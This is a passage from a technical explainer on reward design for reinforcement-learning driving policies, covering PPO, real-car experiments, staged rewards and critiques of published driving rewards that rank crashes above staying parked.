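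A small change in steering can reach these bounds. Suppose the policy with a mean of 0 and a spread of 0.1 drew a steering value of 0.1 that turned out well. If training moves the mean to 0.02, that value becomes 1.2 times as likely. The table gives the result for two advantages and several ratios.

| Advantage A | Ratio ρ | ρA | Clipped version | Value PPO uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
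| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 |

In the second row, the good action is already 1.5 times as likely as before, and making it even more likely doesn't improve the objective. In the third row, a bad action has already become rare enough that making it rarer doesn't improve the objective either. In the last row, a bad action has become more likely, and PPO uses the unclipped value so that training can still correct the mistake. Clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio further outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2, but it doesn't force the ratio to stay within that range.

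Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, none of them driving. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε at 0.2, 0.76 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.3. Without clipping or any other limit, the average was −0.39, mainly because of a very low score on one task. The best version that replaced clipping with a penalty on the difference between the two policies averaged 0.74.

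Training alternates between collecting driving data and updating the policy. In *CORAL*, Saleem and Kim (2026) let the policy drive for 2,048 steps, which is less than two minutes at 20 steps per second. They then update it by going through that data eight times in batches of 256. They add a small bonus for varied actions, which is meant to keep the policy from settling on one behavior too early. The full training run takes 500,000 steps, or about seven hours of simulated driving.

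PPO needs new driving data for each round of training, so it learns slowly from images. Li and colleagues compared it with their own method, in which the network learns to predict how a scene will develop and the policy trains on predicted sequences of 15 steps. Their method reached a return of nearly 200 after 80,000 simulator steps, while PPO, with the same observations, was still below 150 after 300,000.

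A policy can earn a high return without a high success rate, because a car that crashes near the end of its route has already collected most of the reward for progress. Between the weakest image-only version of Li and colleagues' policy and the best version, the average return rose by 23%, from 176.5 to 217.2, while the success rate nearly tripled.

### Learning on a real car

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a Renault Twizy, a small electric car, to follow a lane. It learned in 15 minutes on a 250-metre stretch of private road, using one forward-facing camera. They describe this as the first use of deep reinforcement learning on a full-sized car. Riedmiller and colleagues had earlier taught a car to follow a path of satellite-navigation coordinates by rewarding it for staying close to the path.

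Kendall and colleagues used a much simpler reward. The car earned its forward speed at each step until the safety driver took over, so the return was roughly the distance driven without help. The reward had no term for lane position. The car learned to stay in its lane because the driver took control whenever it left the lane and couldn't recover, which made the driver's judgement part of the objective. Drives also ended if the car exceeded 10 km/h, which worked as a speed limit.

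The researchers trained the policy with deep deterministic policy gradient, an older method than PPO. Its critic scores each action in a given state, and training shifts the policy towards actions with higher scores. The method can reuse data from old drives, which helps when every drive needs a person in the car. They first tuned its settings in a simulator of country roads, where they found that limiting the policy to a fixed set of steering commands made the driving jerky.

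The real-road experiment compared two ways of handling the camera image. When the policy received the raw image, it trained for 37 minutes over 35 drives and then needed one intervention in the test. When a second network first compressed the image into a short list of numbers, the policy trained for 15 minutes over 11 drives and then drove the full 250 metres without intervention. Those 11 drives covered only 195.5 metres in total, so at least some of the test road was new to the policy. A car that drove straight at constant speed needed 11 interventions, which shows that the road was not trivial.

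These results come from only one short road, driven at the speed of a slow cyclist, and are the best that each version achieved. Kendall and colleagues also point out two weaknesses of the reward. It includes no destination, so a policy could learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres such as turning right in Britain. Interventions also become rare as the car improves, which leaves the policy with less to learn from.

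Later projects have gone further, with more help from simulators or people. In *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), a human driver often took control of a real vehicle at the start of training. After 80,000 steps, the vehicle completed its route alone, then got past a stationary vehicle on a second route. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), from the driver-assistance company comma.ai, describes a steering policy that customers' cars use on real roads. The policy learned in a simulator built from human driving. The simulator also supplied the correct actions, so the training was closer to imitation. The paper leaves speed control for future work.

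*DriveZero* comes closest to driving in ordinary traffic. Its developers trained the reward-based policy on scenes from their own recordings, with copies of the policy driving the other cars, and then ran it on a small fleet of real cars. The policy would not receive exact positions on those cars, so they added errors from the cars' sensors to the training data. On a crowded city road, the policy controlled both steering and speed.

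### Rewards that change during training

Saleem and Kim train a policy in CARLA to reach a destination, follow a planned route and obey traffic lights. A policy trained to do all of this from the start may learn none of it, so they begin with short routes and a reward mostly for moving at a suitable speed, then lengthen the routes and change the reward weights.

| Stage | Route length | Progress | Route following | Speed | Smoothness | Traffic lights |
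|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10–20 m | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 20–40 m | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 40–70 m | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 70–100 m | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 100–150 m | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The policy receives 99 numbers, of which 26 describe the route and 64 are laser measurements of the distance to obstacles. The other nine describe traffic lights and the car's own speed and controls.

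The route-following term combines heading with distance from the route. In a 3.5-metre lane, a car that is 35 centimetres off the route loses 0.016 points per step in the first stage and 0.08 in the last. The rules for ending a drive also become stricter. At first the car may spend six seconds in the opposite lane, but by the last stage only 0.7 seconds.

The speed term, which Saleem and Kim call the safety reward, has a target that depends on the bend ahead:

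target = 2.5 + (base − 2.5) × (1 − k)²

Here k is 0 on a straight road and rises to 1 for a bend with a radius of 12 metres or less. In the last stage the base speed is 6.5 metres per second, so the target is 6.5 on a straight road and 3.5 in a bend with a radius of 24 metres. The reward is 1 at the target speed and falls in proportion as the actual speed moves away from it. Posted limits do not affect the target either, but they would seldom matter when it is at most 23 km/h.

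After training in one simulated town, the policy drove 100 routes in each of eight towns, seven of them new to it.

| Town | Success | Collisions | Average distance from route | Red lights run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town05 (training) | 99% | 1% | 0.19 m | 71 of 176 |
| Town06 | 98% | 2% | 0.17 m | 7 of 24 |
| Town10 | 97% | 3% | 0.32 m | 38 of 113 |
| Town03 | 94% | 5% | 0.28 m | 58 of 111 |
| Town01 | 93% | 7% | 0.23 m | 55 of 121 |
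| Town02 | 83% | 16% | 0.27 m | 28 of 185 |
| Town07 | 78% | 22% | 0.34 m | 31 of 77 |
| Town04 | 68% | 25% | 0.26 m | 59 of 179 |

The average distance from the route stayed below 0.35 metres in every town, so the policy had not just memorised the streets of one. But a low average didn't guarantee safe arrival, because it can include a few seconds in which the car leaves the road. In Town04, the car stayed closer to its route than in Town10 but still collided in a quarter of its drives.

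To test the staged training, Saleem and Kim repeated it with parts of the schedule switched off. Using the final reward weights from the start reduced success in the training town from 99% to 72%. Using full-length routes from the start reduced it to 90%, and making both changes reduced it to 55%. The policy trained with both changes still covered 87% of the route on average, so it had mostly learned to drive but often failed before the end. Each figure comes from a single training run.

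The policy also did far better than two other PPO systems, which reached the goal in 5% and 10% of drives on the longest routes. This comparison is less informative because those systems used camera images and different rewards. Their rewards measured distance from the centre of whatever lane the car was in, so a car could take a wrong turn and still score well for lane keeping.

The car did worst at red lights, running 347 of 986. The reward sizes may partly explain this. In the last stage, running a red light carries a penalty of 8 points, while reaching the goal of a 125-metre route earns 1,300. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 20 steps per second, that bonus is worth 174 points to a car ten seconds from the goal. Waiting five seconds at a light reduces it to 64, so the car loses 110 points to avoid a penalty of 8. The comparison is rough because Saleem and Kim also reward correct stops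 and rescale all rewards during training.

The eight towns had no other vehicles or pedestrians, so Saleem and Kim's policy never had to adjust its speed to follow another car, which is what the Intelligent Driver Model does. When they removed the laser measurements and retrained the policy, it still succeeded in 98% of drives in the training town, so it could manage there without detecting obstacles. Chen and colleagues included 20 to 60 other vehicles. In towns where it had not trained, their policy drove up to 84% further between violations than the methods they compared it with.

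## Why is it hard to score a whole drive with one number?

Saleem and Kim's reward gives far more weight to arriving than to stopping at red lights. Training does not test whether such weights are sensible. Knox and colleagues point out that the standard reinforcement learning textbook has only four paragraphs on choosing a reward when no measure of success exists yet. They examined published rewards for driving and found serious mistakes, some of which take only a few lines of arithmetic to expose.

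### Four difficulties

Driving has many attributes, meaning outcomes that make one drive better than another. Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. A designer has to find a measure for each and then combine the measures into one number.

Many people also have a stake in the result, including passengers, taxi companies, carmakers, regulators, cyclists and residents. The weight each group should get may differ between regions, and even between two trips in the same car. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses a small part of this problem. It has separate rewards for fast driving, comfortable driving and stopping, and uses the passenger's request to select one, but people outside the car, such as cyclists, can't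 make requests.

Knox and colleagues also found no established method for judging a reward. In their experience, designers train a policy, watch it drive and consider which part of the reward might have caused any bad behaviour. This makes it hard to tell faults in the reward from faults in the training.

The last difficulty is delay, because much of a drive's value depends on whether the car arrives. A 10-kilometre drive at 50 km/h takes 12 minutes, or 7,200 steps of a tenth of a second. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward one minute away counts for about 0.2% of its value, so a bonus for arriving has practically no effect on how the car sets off. Designers are therefore tempted to use reward shaping, which here means rewarding behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying in the lane centre.

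### Paying for behaviour instead of results

Knox and colleagues advise designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". One reward they examined penalises every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Another, for a racing game, penalised distance from the middle of the track. Its designers reported that the cars did not take the best line through bends, partly because they kept returning to the middle.

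Real outcomes can also conflict. A fuel penalty discourages acceleration, even when accelerating would avoid a collision. But if the weights are right, the collision penalty far outweighs the fuel penalty, and the best drive still gets the best total score. A shaping term, such as a reward for staying centred in the lane, has no correct weight in this sense, because nobody wants a centred car for its own sake.

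Some forms of shaping leave the task unchanged. In the best-known one, the designer gives every state s a value Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward:

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a car moves one metre off the lane centre to give a cyclist room and returns five seconds later. With a penalty of 0.1 per metre per step, it loses 5 points over 50 steps. If the car is instead rewarded for the change in a potential Φ, equal to −0.1 for each metre from the centre, and there is no discounting, it loses 0.1 when it moves out and gets 0.1 back when it returns. The policy still receives an immediate signal about its position, but the net penalty for giving the cyclist room is zero.

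This method preserves the best policies. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proves that it also preserves the ranking of all other policies if they start from the same mix of situations. Knox warns in the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that users often overlook the assumptions behind such guarantees. One assumption is that the learner stores a separate value for each state, which a neural network does not do.

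### Eight checks and a survey

Knox and colleagues turned their criticisms into eight checks a designer can run on a reward. A reward that fails any of the first four is faulty, while failing any of the others is a warning.

| Check | What to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Reward for behaviour, with no guarantee that it leaves the task unchanged | A bonus for overtaking |
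| 2. Wrong order | People agree that one drive is better, but another has the higher return | A crash scores more than staying parked |
| 3. Wrong risk tolerance | Driving scores more than parking even at an unacceptable crash rate | One crash per kilometre |
| 4. Loophole | Trained policies repeat bad behaviour that raises their return | Circling to collect progress reward |
| 5. Missing attribute | The reward leaves out an outcome that matters | No term for comfort, so the car jerks |
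| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome | A collision penalty and a charge for repairs |
| 7. Trial and error | The designer adjusts the reward until a policy drives well | Raising a weight after a bad training run |
| 8. Incomplete description | A publication omits part of the task | No discount factor or step length |

They applied these checks to 19 papers published between 2017 and 2020, mostly at leading robotics and machine-learning venues. Thirteen clearly used shaping, two arguably did and four did not. They reconstructed the whole task for ten of the papers, usually by writing to the researchers, because only one paper had described it in full. Eight of these ten used shaping, and none of the eight separated it from the reward for outcomes. Researchers on eight papers explained how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error.

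Designing a reward by trial and error can produce one that works only with one training method or in one situation. In a survey by Knox and others, 92% of 24 reinforcement-learning experts had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Knox also describes an experiment in which experts wrote rewards for a simple game about finding food and water. One participant's first reward led to an average score of 138,092 with one training method, but their final choice led to a score of 1,031 with the same method. Of the participants, 68% fitted their rewards too closely to the conditions in which they had tested them.

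### Is a crash better than staying parked?

The second check needs a pair of drives that almost everyone would rank the same way. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays safely parked. They could make this comparison for nine of the ten reconstructed rewards, and seven of those nine gave the drive that crashed a higher return. The table includes six of the nine.

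| Task and year | Parked | Crash halfway | Successful drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's original reward, 2017 | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout, 2019 | −50 | 602 | 1,225 |
| Motorway, 2019 | 0 | 674 | 1,358 |
| City driving, 2020 | −3,711 | 175 | 550 |
| Crossing a junction, 2018 | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd, 2019 | −120 | −2,342 | −31 |

CARLA's original reward gave the car one point for each metre of progress and took off 0.00002 points for a collision that caused the maximum damage, so a car that crashed after 500 metres kept almost all its points. In the city-driving task of 2020, the problem was mostly that a stationary car lost points every second for being below its target speed. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) explains that when an obstacle blocks the road, the car may crash into it because the penalties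 for waiting add up to more than the penalty for a collision.

These returns are estimates. Knox and colleagues had to assume a route length for several papers, often one kilometre, but most of the gaps are far too large for a different route length to eliminate. They also left out discounting, which they treat as part of the training method, not the task. One of the seven rewards that failed was for a racing game, where crashes don't injure anyone.

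### How many crashes does a penalty allow?

A reward can rank a guaranteed crash below staying parked and still favour very dangerous driving. The third check therefore calculates how often a car can crash before its average return falls to that of a parked car.

Suppose a successful 10-kilometre drive earns 100 points, at 10 points per kilometre, and parking earns nothing. A car that crashes halfway has earned 50 points and then loses a penalty C. If p is the share of drives that succeed, driving and parking have the same average return when

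100p + (1 − p)(50 − C) = 0

The number of successful drives per crash is then p/(1 − p) = (C − 50)/100. Each success covers 10 kilometres and each crash covers 5, so the distance per crash at this break-even point is

10 × (C − 50)/100 + 5 = C/10 kilometres

| Penalty C | Return for a crash halfway | Break-even distance per crash |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | none, since a crash always beats parking |
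| 100 | −50 | 10 km |
| 20,000 | −19,950 | 2,000 km |
| 10 million | −9,999,950 | 1 million km |

With a crash penalty of 100, a car that drives 20 kilometres and crashes twice scores the same as a parked car. To lower that break-even rate to one crash per million kilometres, the designer needs a penalty of 10 million, which is 100,000 times the reward for a successful trip.

Only two of the nine published rewards passed the second check, and both failed this one. The junction reward broke even at about five successful crossings per crash, or 0.11 kilometres of driving. The reward for driving through a crowd broke even at 1.02 kilometres per crash. (For that reward, the paper's appendix prints a crash return of −516, but the 1.02 follows from −2,342, which is what the formula gives.)

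Knox and colleagues compared these distances with police-reported collisions in the United States. Even under the stricter reward, driving would score higher than parking for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. That estimate is about 2,000 kilometres per crash, which corresponds to a penalty of 20,000 in the example. They estimated that a drunk teenager's risk is 37 times a sober one's, so requiring a policy to be as safe as a sober teenager would take a penalty of around 750,000.

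A trained policy may crash far less often than the break-even rate, which is only the rate at which driving stops being worthwhile. But the penalty still affects every choice between speed and safety. Waiting for a larger gap in traffic might lose the car one point, the value of 100 metres of progress. Waiting is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a collision by at least about one in 100 when the penalty is 100 points, or one in 10 million when the penalty is 10 million.

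### Would a large penalty stop the car from moving?

Early in training, a policy crashes often. If half its drives end in a crash at the halfway point, a penalty of 100 leaves it with an average return of 25, which is better than staying parked. A penalty of 10 million gives it an average of about −5 million. Training then makes the policy more likely to stay parked, and a car that never moves can't learn to drive better.

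*DriveMind* (2025) reports that two policies trained with only a penalty of 1 for a collision ended up almost stationary. This is weak evidence for the objection to large penalties, because without a reward for progress, standing still is a perfect solution whatever the penalty. Better evidence comes from another policy, which had both a heavy collision penalty and a reward for moving forward. It drove comfortably but often too cautiously.

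Knox and colleagues reply that the reward defines the task, so it should not depend on how well the policy currently drives. Developers can start with a policy that already drives reasonably well, such as one trained by imitation. They can also start with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy improves. In the example, a policy that crashes on every second drive scores the same as parking when the penalty is 150, and one that crashes every 1,000 kilometres does so when the penalty is 10,000. A designer could therefore raise the penalty as the driving gets safer, keeping it just below the level at which parking would score higher.

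Saleem and Kim's results give this idea some support, because staged training worked better than using the final weights from the start. But they did not raise a collision penalty towards a realistic value, and their roads had no other traffic.

Rare crashes would remain a problem even for a good policy, because it would have few of them to learn from. At 50 km/h, DriveZero's 300 years of simulated practice would come to about 130 million kilometres. A policy that crashed once per million kilometres would have only about 130 crashes in that distance. Training software can also change the relative weights the designer chose. Knox gives the example of a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for arriving. Some training programs clip large rewards, and limiting these to between −1 and 1 would give the two equal weight.

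### Progress, legality and comfort

The calculation so far has scored progress simply, at 10 points per kilometre. Knox and colleagues show the problem with rewarding progress in proportion to distance by comparing two taxi services. One always stops exactly halfway to the destination. The other cancels half its trips before they start and completes the rest. Both make 50% of the possible progress on average, so the reward ranks them equally. Knox and colleagues would rather use the service that cancels, since a stranded passenger may be worse off than one who never left home.

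Rewarding only arrival would separate the two services, but it would score a trip that ends 50 metres from the door the same as one that ends far away. A better measure might start at 0, fall to −0.3 halfway and rise to 1 at the destination. The service that stops halfway would then average −0.3, and the one that cancels would average 0.5. However, a car would lose points during the first part of every trip, so a policy still learning to set off would be penalised for doing so. The right curve also depends on the passenger. Someone going to a pharmacy for urgent medicine loses more by being stranded than someone going there for a snack, and the car seldom has information about the purpose of the trip.

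Legality is hard to score even though laws come with penalties. These include fines, hours spent with police or in court, and possibly prison, and there is no obvious way to convert them to a common unit. They also leave out the harm to other people, and a designer who adds a term for that harm may partly duplicate the penalty for collisions. Someone would also have to put each region's laws into a form that a computer can apply. None of the rewards that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed had a way to handle several traffic laws together or to relax one when the situation called for it.

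Comfort involves more than smooth movement. A passenger may be frightened when the car brakes later than expected, even if it was never in danger of stopping too late. Surveys could measure this, but people do not report their experiences reliably, and a questionnaire after every ride would be a nuisance. Knox and colleagues suggest checking whether passengers use the service again, although that also depends on price and waiting time. The main industry standard that Abouelazm and colleagues found measures vibration of the spine, and its results depend on the passenger's age and height. Some designers instead penalise hard braking, but this can conflict with safety.

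Even good measures of all three might not combine into a good single score. If success means arriving without a collision, no amount of comfort should make up for a crash, but in a weighted sum, enough comfort can.

### Putting a price on everything

Knox and colleagues propose money as a possible common unit. The return of a drive would be the change it causes in the expected net profit of everyone affected. Outcomes that have no market would also need a price, which they suggest basing on what people are willing to pay. The US Department of Transportation already values deaths in a similar way. In 2020 it valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. It uses this figure to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost.

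Suppose that saving a minute is worth 50 cents to a passenger, and that the objective counts a death as a loss of about $11.5 million. If two options otherwise differ only in the risk of death, the objective favours the one that is a minute faster as long as it adds less than one chance in 23 million of killing someone. This trade-off is uncomfortable, but every reward with terms for speed and collisions includes a similar one. Stating it in dollars lets people outside the project understand and dispute it.

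Converting rewards to money also shows how low some penalties are. If a kilometre of travel is worth a dollar, the crash penalty in Li and colleagues' four-term reward is about four cents.

Even with a common unit, the designer must decide how much weight to give each person's interests. Wealthier people can pay more to save time, so prices based on willingness to pay would give their journeys more weight unless the designer used the same value for everyone, as the Department does for deaths. A total across everyone affected also doesn't show that the passenger gets the saved minute while a pedestrian bears part of the risk.

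Laws fit badly into this scheme as well. If breaking a rule costs a $100 fine, and a passenger would pay $200 to catch a flight, the objective favours breaking the rule. The designer could include the costs that fall on other people, but those are the hard ones to estimate. Pricing outcomes in money doesn't help with delayed feedback either, since a single death would still outweigh millions of ordinary trips.

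Knox and colleagues knew of nobody who had trained a driving policy this way. Three years later, Abouelazm and colleagues found that the rewards they reviewed left out even fuel and other running costs. For now, money is more useful for checking a set of weights than for replacing them.

### Rewards since the survey

The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues found much the same habits. It cites thirteen papers that simply add their terms, nine that use weights set by hand, and nine that leave out comfort. Several of these papers also appear in the earlier survey, so the review is not entirely independent evidence. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 studies that used CARLA. Distance from the lane centre, a typical shaping term, is still among the most common parts of a reward, along with collision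 penalties and speed control.

Newer rewards also often score a drive with a crash above staying parked. Under Li and colleagues' reward, a car that crashes halfway earns more than a parked car on any route longer than about 77 metres. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1 point for reaching the goal, subtracts 0.75 for a collision, and lets the drive continue afterwards. A car that hits another and still arrives therefore gets 0.25, while a parked car gets 0. The paper's policy was meant for simulated traffic, where collisions matter less.

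*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives a reward of 25 points for arriving and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Counting only these terms, a car that hits a pedestrian on five of every eight drives and arrives on the other three scores zero, the same as a parked car. A system can also limit risk outside its reward, so this figure doesn't predict how the car will drive.

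*SceneFactory* (2026) is more open about shaping, and labels six of its ten reward terms as shaping terms. It gives 45 points for reaching the goal and subtracts 6 for a collision. To keep the policy from learning to stop and wait, it subtracts 0.05 for every step in which the car moves slower than 1 metre per second. A car that waits for 120 steps therefore loses as many points as one that crashes.

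A policy trained with a small collision penalty can still drive well. DriveZero's penalty is smaller than the reward for a perfect drive, yet its policy did best in the nuPlan comparison. A car that crashes loses all later reward as well as incurring the penalty, and in many scenes the safest path is also quick. The size of the penalty matters most when safety and progress conflict.

Some designers now multiply reward terms instead of adding them. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies the reward for progress by factors for the route, lane alignment, speed, time to collision and comfort. Poor driving can shrink the reward for progress but can't make it negative. If the car collides or strays more than half a metre off the road, a flat −5 replaces the reward for that 3.2-second stretch. A stationary car makes no progress and scores zero, so within a single stretch, crashing is worse than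 stopping. Over a longer drive, however, the reward from earlier stretches can easily outweigh the −5.

Multiplication has its own trap, which is why entrants could gain by ending drives early under CARLA's older driving score. If a policy has n collisions with vehicles per route, spread evenly, and each multiplies the score by 0.6, its expected score after completing a fraction x of the route is roughly

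100x × 0.6^(nx)

The score is highest when the car completes a fraction x = 1.96/n of the route, where n is the number of collisions it would have over the full route. If n is ten, a car that stops after about 20% of the route scores 7, while one that finishes scores 0.6. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger et al., 2024) demonstrated this incentive mathematically and proposed a change. The best entry it lists scored 6.9 after completing an average of 18% of each route. CARLA has since replaced the formula, but *PlanT 2.0* (2025) still had to use a corrected score for long routes.

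Researchers still tune rewards by trial and error, though some of this is now automated. In *LearningFlow* (2025), language models analyse a driving reward and propose changes to it during training. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask et al., 2026) varies most of the reward weights at random and gives the policy their values, rather than settling on one set.

### Measuring agreement with people

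The clearest advance has been on the lack of a method for judging rewards. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, with Knox among them, devised a score called the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person compares pairs of drives, and the score measures how often the reward ranks them the same way. If there are no ties, it is

(P − Q) / (P + Q)

where P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

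Suppose a successful drive returns 10, parking 0 and a crash −50. A policy that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above parking, while a sensible person ranks it below. The four options (success, parking, a crash and this policy) form six pairs, and the reward agrees with the person on five of them, which gives a rank correlation coefficient of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A coefficient below 1 shows that the rankings differ, but it counts every pair equally, so it doesn't reflect how serious it is to prefer a car that crashes on one trip in ten to one that stays parked.

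The score can be calculated without training a policy, so it is quick to use. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between rewards for the food-and-water game. They chose rewards that led to good policies 41% more often when they had access to the score.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether the score also helps people set weights. Eleven practitioners adjusted eight reward weights for a simulated moon landing. Policies trained with the resulting rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the designer had the score and in 20% when the designer did not. The groups had only six and five members, and results varied widely within each. Even with the score, participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it, and they had to satisfy only one expert.

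## How does a written reward come to differ from the driving rule behind it?

Adjusting weights helps only if the terms measure the right things. Rules written for people contain words such as "unless" and "necessary", which a designer has to turn into measurements. For example, many driving rewards include some version of the first half of the rule "stay in your lane unless you must leave it".

The designer has to base the reward on something measurable. Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, subtract half a point per step for each metre between the car and the centre of its planned route. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) subtracts 20 points for every step in the wrong lane. Unlike a wrong-lane penalty, a distance penalty also applies to a car that moves over within its lane to give a cyclist room.

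The designer must also decide when the penalty applies. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) switches off its lane-centre penalty inside junctions. In nuPlan, it also ignores the first half metre of deviation, because cars parked at the roadside can make the middle of the lane a poor place to drive. Finally, the designer chooses a weight and adds the result to the other terms, by which point the rule's exceptions have often been lost.

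### A parked van and a queue at a red light

Suppose a car earns 1 point per metre of progress and loses w points for each step it spends over the centre line. It comes up behind a parked van. Passing the van gains 20 metres but takes 30 steps over the line, so it earns 20 − 30w points. The practice scene ends soon afterwards, so a car that stays behind the van earns nothing.

If the obstacle is instead a queue of cars at a light that stays red until the end of the scene, going round the queue also gains 20 metres and takes 30 steps.

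| Penalty per step | Return for going round | Return for waiting | Behind the van | Behind the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 0 | Waits for ever (wrong) | Waits (right) |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0 | Goes round (right) | Goes round (wrong) |

The car scores higher by going round both vehicles if the penalty is below two-thirds of a point, and by waiting behind both if it is higher. No penalty produces the right behaviour in both cases, because the reward doesn't depend on why the vehicle ahead has stopped. The policy may receive the colour of the light as an input, but this reward doesn't train it to respond to that colour.

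In a longer drive, the queue eventually moves off and a car that waited gets its 20 metres without a penalty. Some weights would then separate the two cases, but those weights would depend on how long the light stays red, how much road lies beyond it and how heavily training discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, 20 points earned 30 seconds from now count for only about 1.

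A time limit can cause the same trouble. *Dreaming Across Towns* ends a drive after three seconds of continuous driving in the wrong lane. A manoeuvre that kept the car in that lane for thirty steps of a tenth of a second would reach the limit, so going round a slightly longer van would end the drive.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides such loopholes into those caused by a flawed reward and those caused by a simulator with too few constraints. Overtaking the queue is caused by a flawed reward. The boundary between the two categories is fuzzy, as the paper acknowledges. For example, Sisask et al. found policies that avoid a red-light penalty by using the oncoming lane, and a designer could fix this by changing either the penalty or the stop line on the map.

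### Writing the exception into the reward

German law generally forbids drivers to cross a solid line but allows it when their lane is blocked. Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024) wrote this exception into a reward in *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*. The policy loses points when its planned path leaves the lane, but the penalty's weight drops to a tenth when the car approaches an obstacle.

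In the example with a penalty of 1, this exception makes going round the van worth 20 − 3 = 17 points. Going round the queue is still worth −10, as long as the queue doesn't count as an obstacle, so the exception depends on a reliable definition of "obstacle". Bogdoll and colleagues take this information directly from the simulator, while a real car would have to work it out from its sensors. Each of their 1,000 scenes has an object blocking the lane, so the experiment doesn't test whether a policy would wait behind a queue.

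The exception is also broader than the law. When the car approaches an obstacle, the penalty for leaving the road drops to a tenth of its usual value as well.

Changing the reward had no clear effect on policies that controlled steering and acceleration directly. It helped a policy that chose short paths for a separate controller to follow, but that policy still failed some scenes. In most failures, the car returned to its own lane too early.

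Exceptions are another way to build the reason for a stop into a reward. Saleem and Kim end a drive when the car has been almost stationary for 30 seconds, unless it is legitimately waiting at a red light. Stopping for a level crossing or a police officer's signal would need a further exception, and each exception needs its own measurement.

### Roach and the green light

Another approach is to let a rule-based program decide how fast the car should be going, and reward the policy for matching that speed. Zhang and colleagues did this for Roach, a policy trained in CARLA with PPO. Its reward for an ordinary step is

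r = 1 − |v − v*|/6 − 0.5d − θ − j

Here v is the car's speed in metres per second, v* the desired speed, d the distance from the centre of the route in metres and θ the angle between the car and the route in radians. The last term, j, is 0.1 if the steering has changed noticeably since the previous step and 0 otherwise. A collision or a traffic violation ends the drive and brings a penalty of 1 point plus the car's speed.

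The desired speed is 6 metres per second on a clear road and falls to zero as the car approaches an obstacle or a red light. A car standing behind a parked van matches the desired speed, so it earns 1 point per step, as much as a car driving perfectly on an open road. Roach's rules end the drive after 90 seconds without movement and deduct only 1 point, but by then the car has collected about 900.

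Zhang and colleagues describe other faults caused by the program. It treats vehicles in neighbouring lanes as obstacles, so Roach slows down for them on motorways. It also misses vehicles and pedestrians to the right of the car, and Roach tends to collide after right turns. They recommend a better obstacle detector or a reward that doesn't need one.

Jaeger and colleagues found that Roach's reward sometimes teaches a policy to wait at green lights. Lights in CARLA are often red for much longer than they are green, and a stationary car receives the full speed reward whenever its light is red. Suppose a light is red for 50 seconds of every minute and the simulator runs at ten steps per second. A car that never moves receives 500 points per minute, while a perfect driver receives 600. A policy early in training that is 2 metres per second off the desired speed, half a metre off the route and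 constantly adjusting the steering receives about 190, and may also crash.

Waiting is a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the policy lower the return even though a very different policy would do better. Jaeger and colleagues' example comes from a policy trained for about 2 million steps. Many training runs later got past waiting, but one fully trained policy still slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second as it approached a green light, then sped up after passing it. The researchers suspect that slowing down raised its chance of meeting a red light. They don't report how often either behaviour occurred.

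Roach's reward also has a version of the lane rule. A drive ends if the car moves more than 3.5 metres (about the width of a lane) from the centre of the route. On roads with several lanes, the car has to change lane where the route does, regardless of traffic. Jaeger and colleagues found that this often led to collisions.

### Route completion with penalties

CaRL, the policy that Jaeger and colleagues trained, earns points only for completing its route. The reward for each step is

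r = RC × p₁p₂p₃p₄p₅ − T

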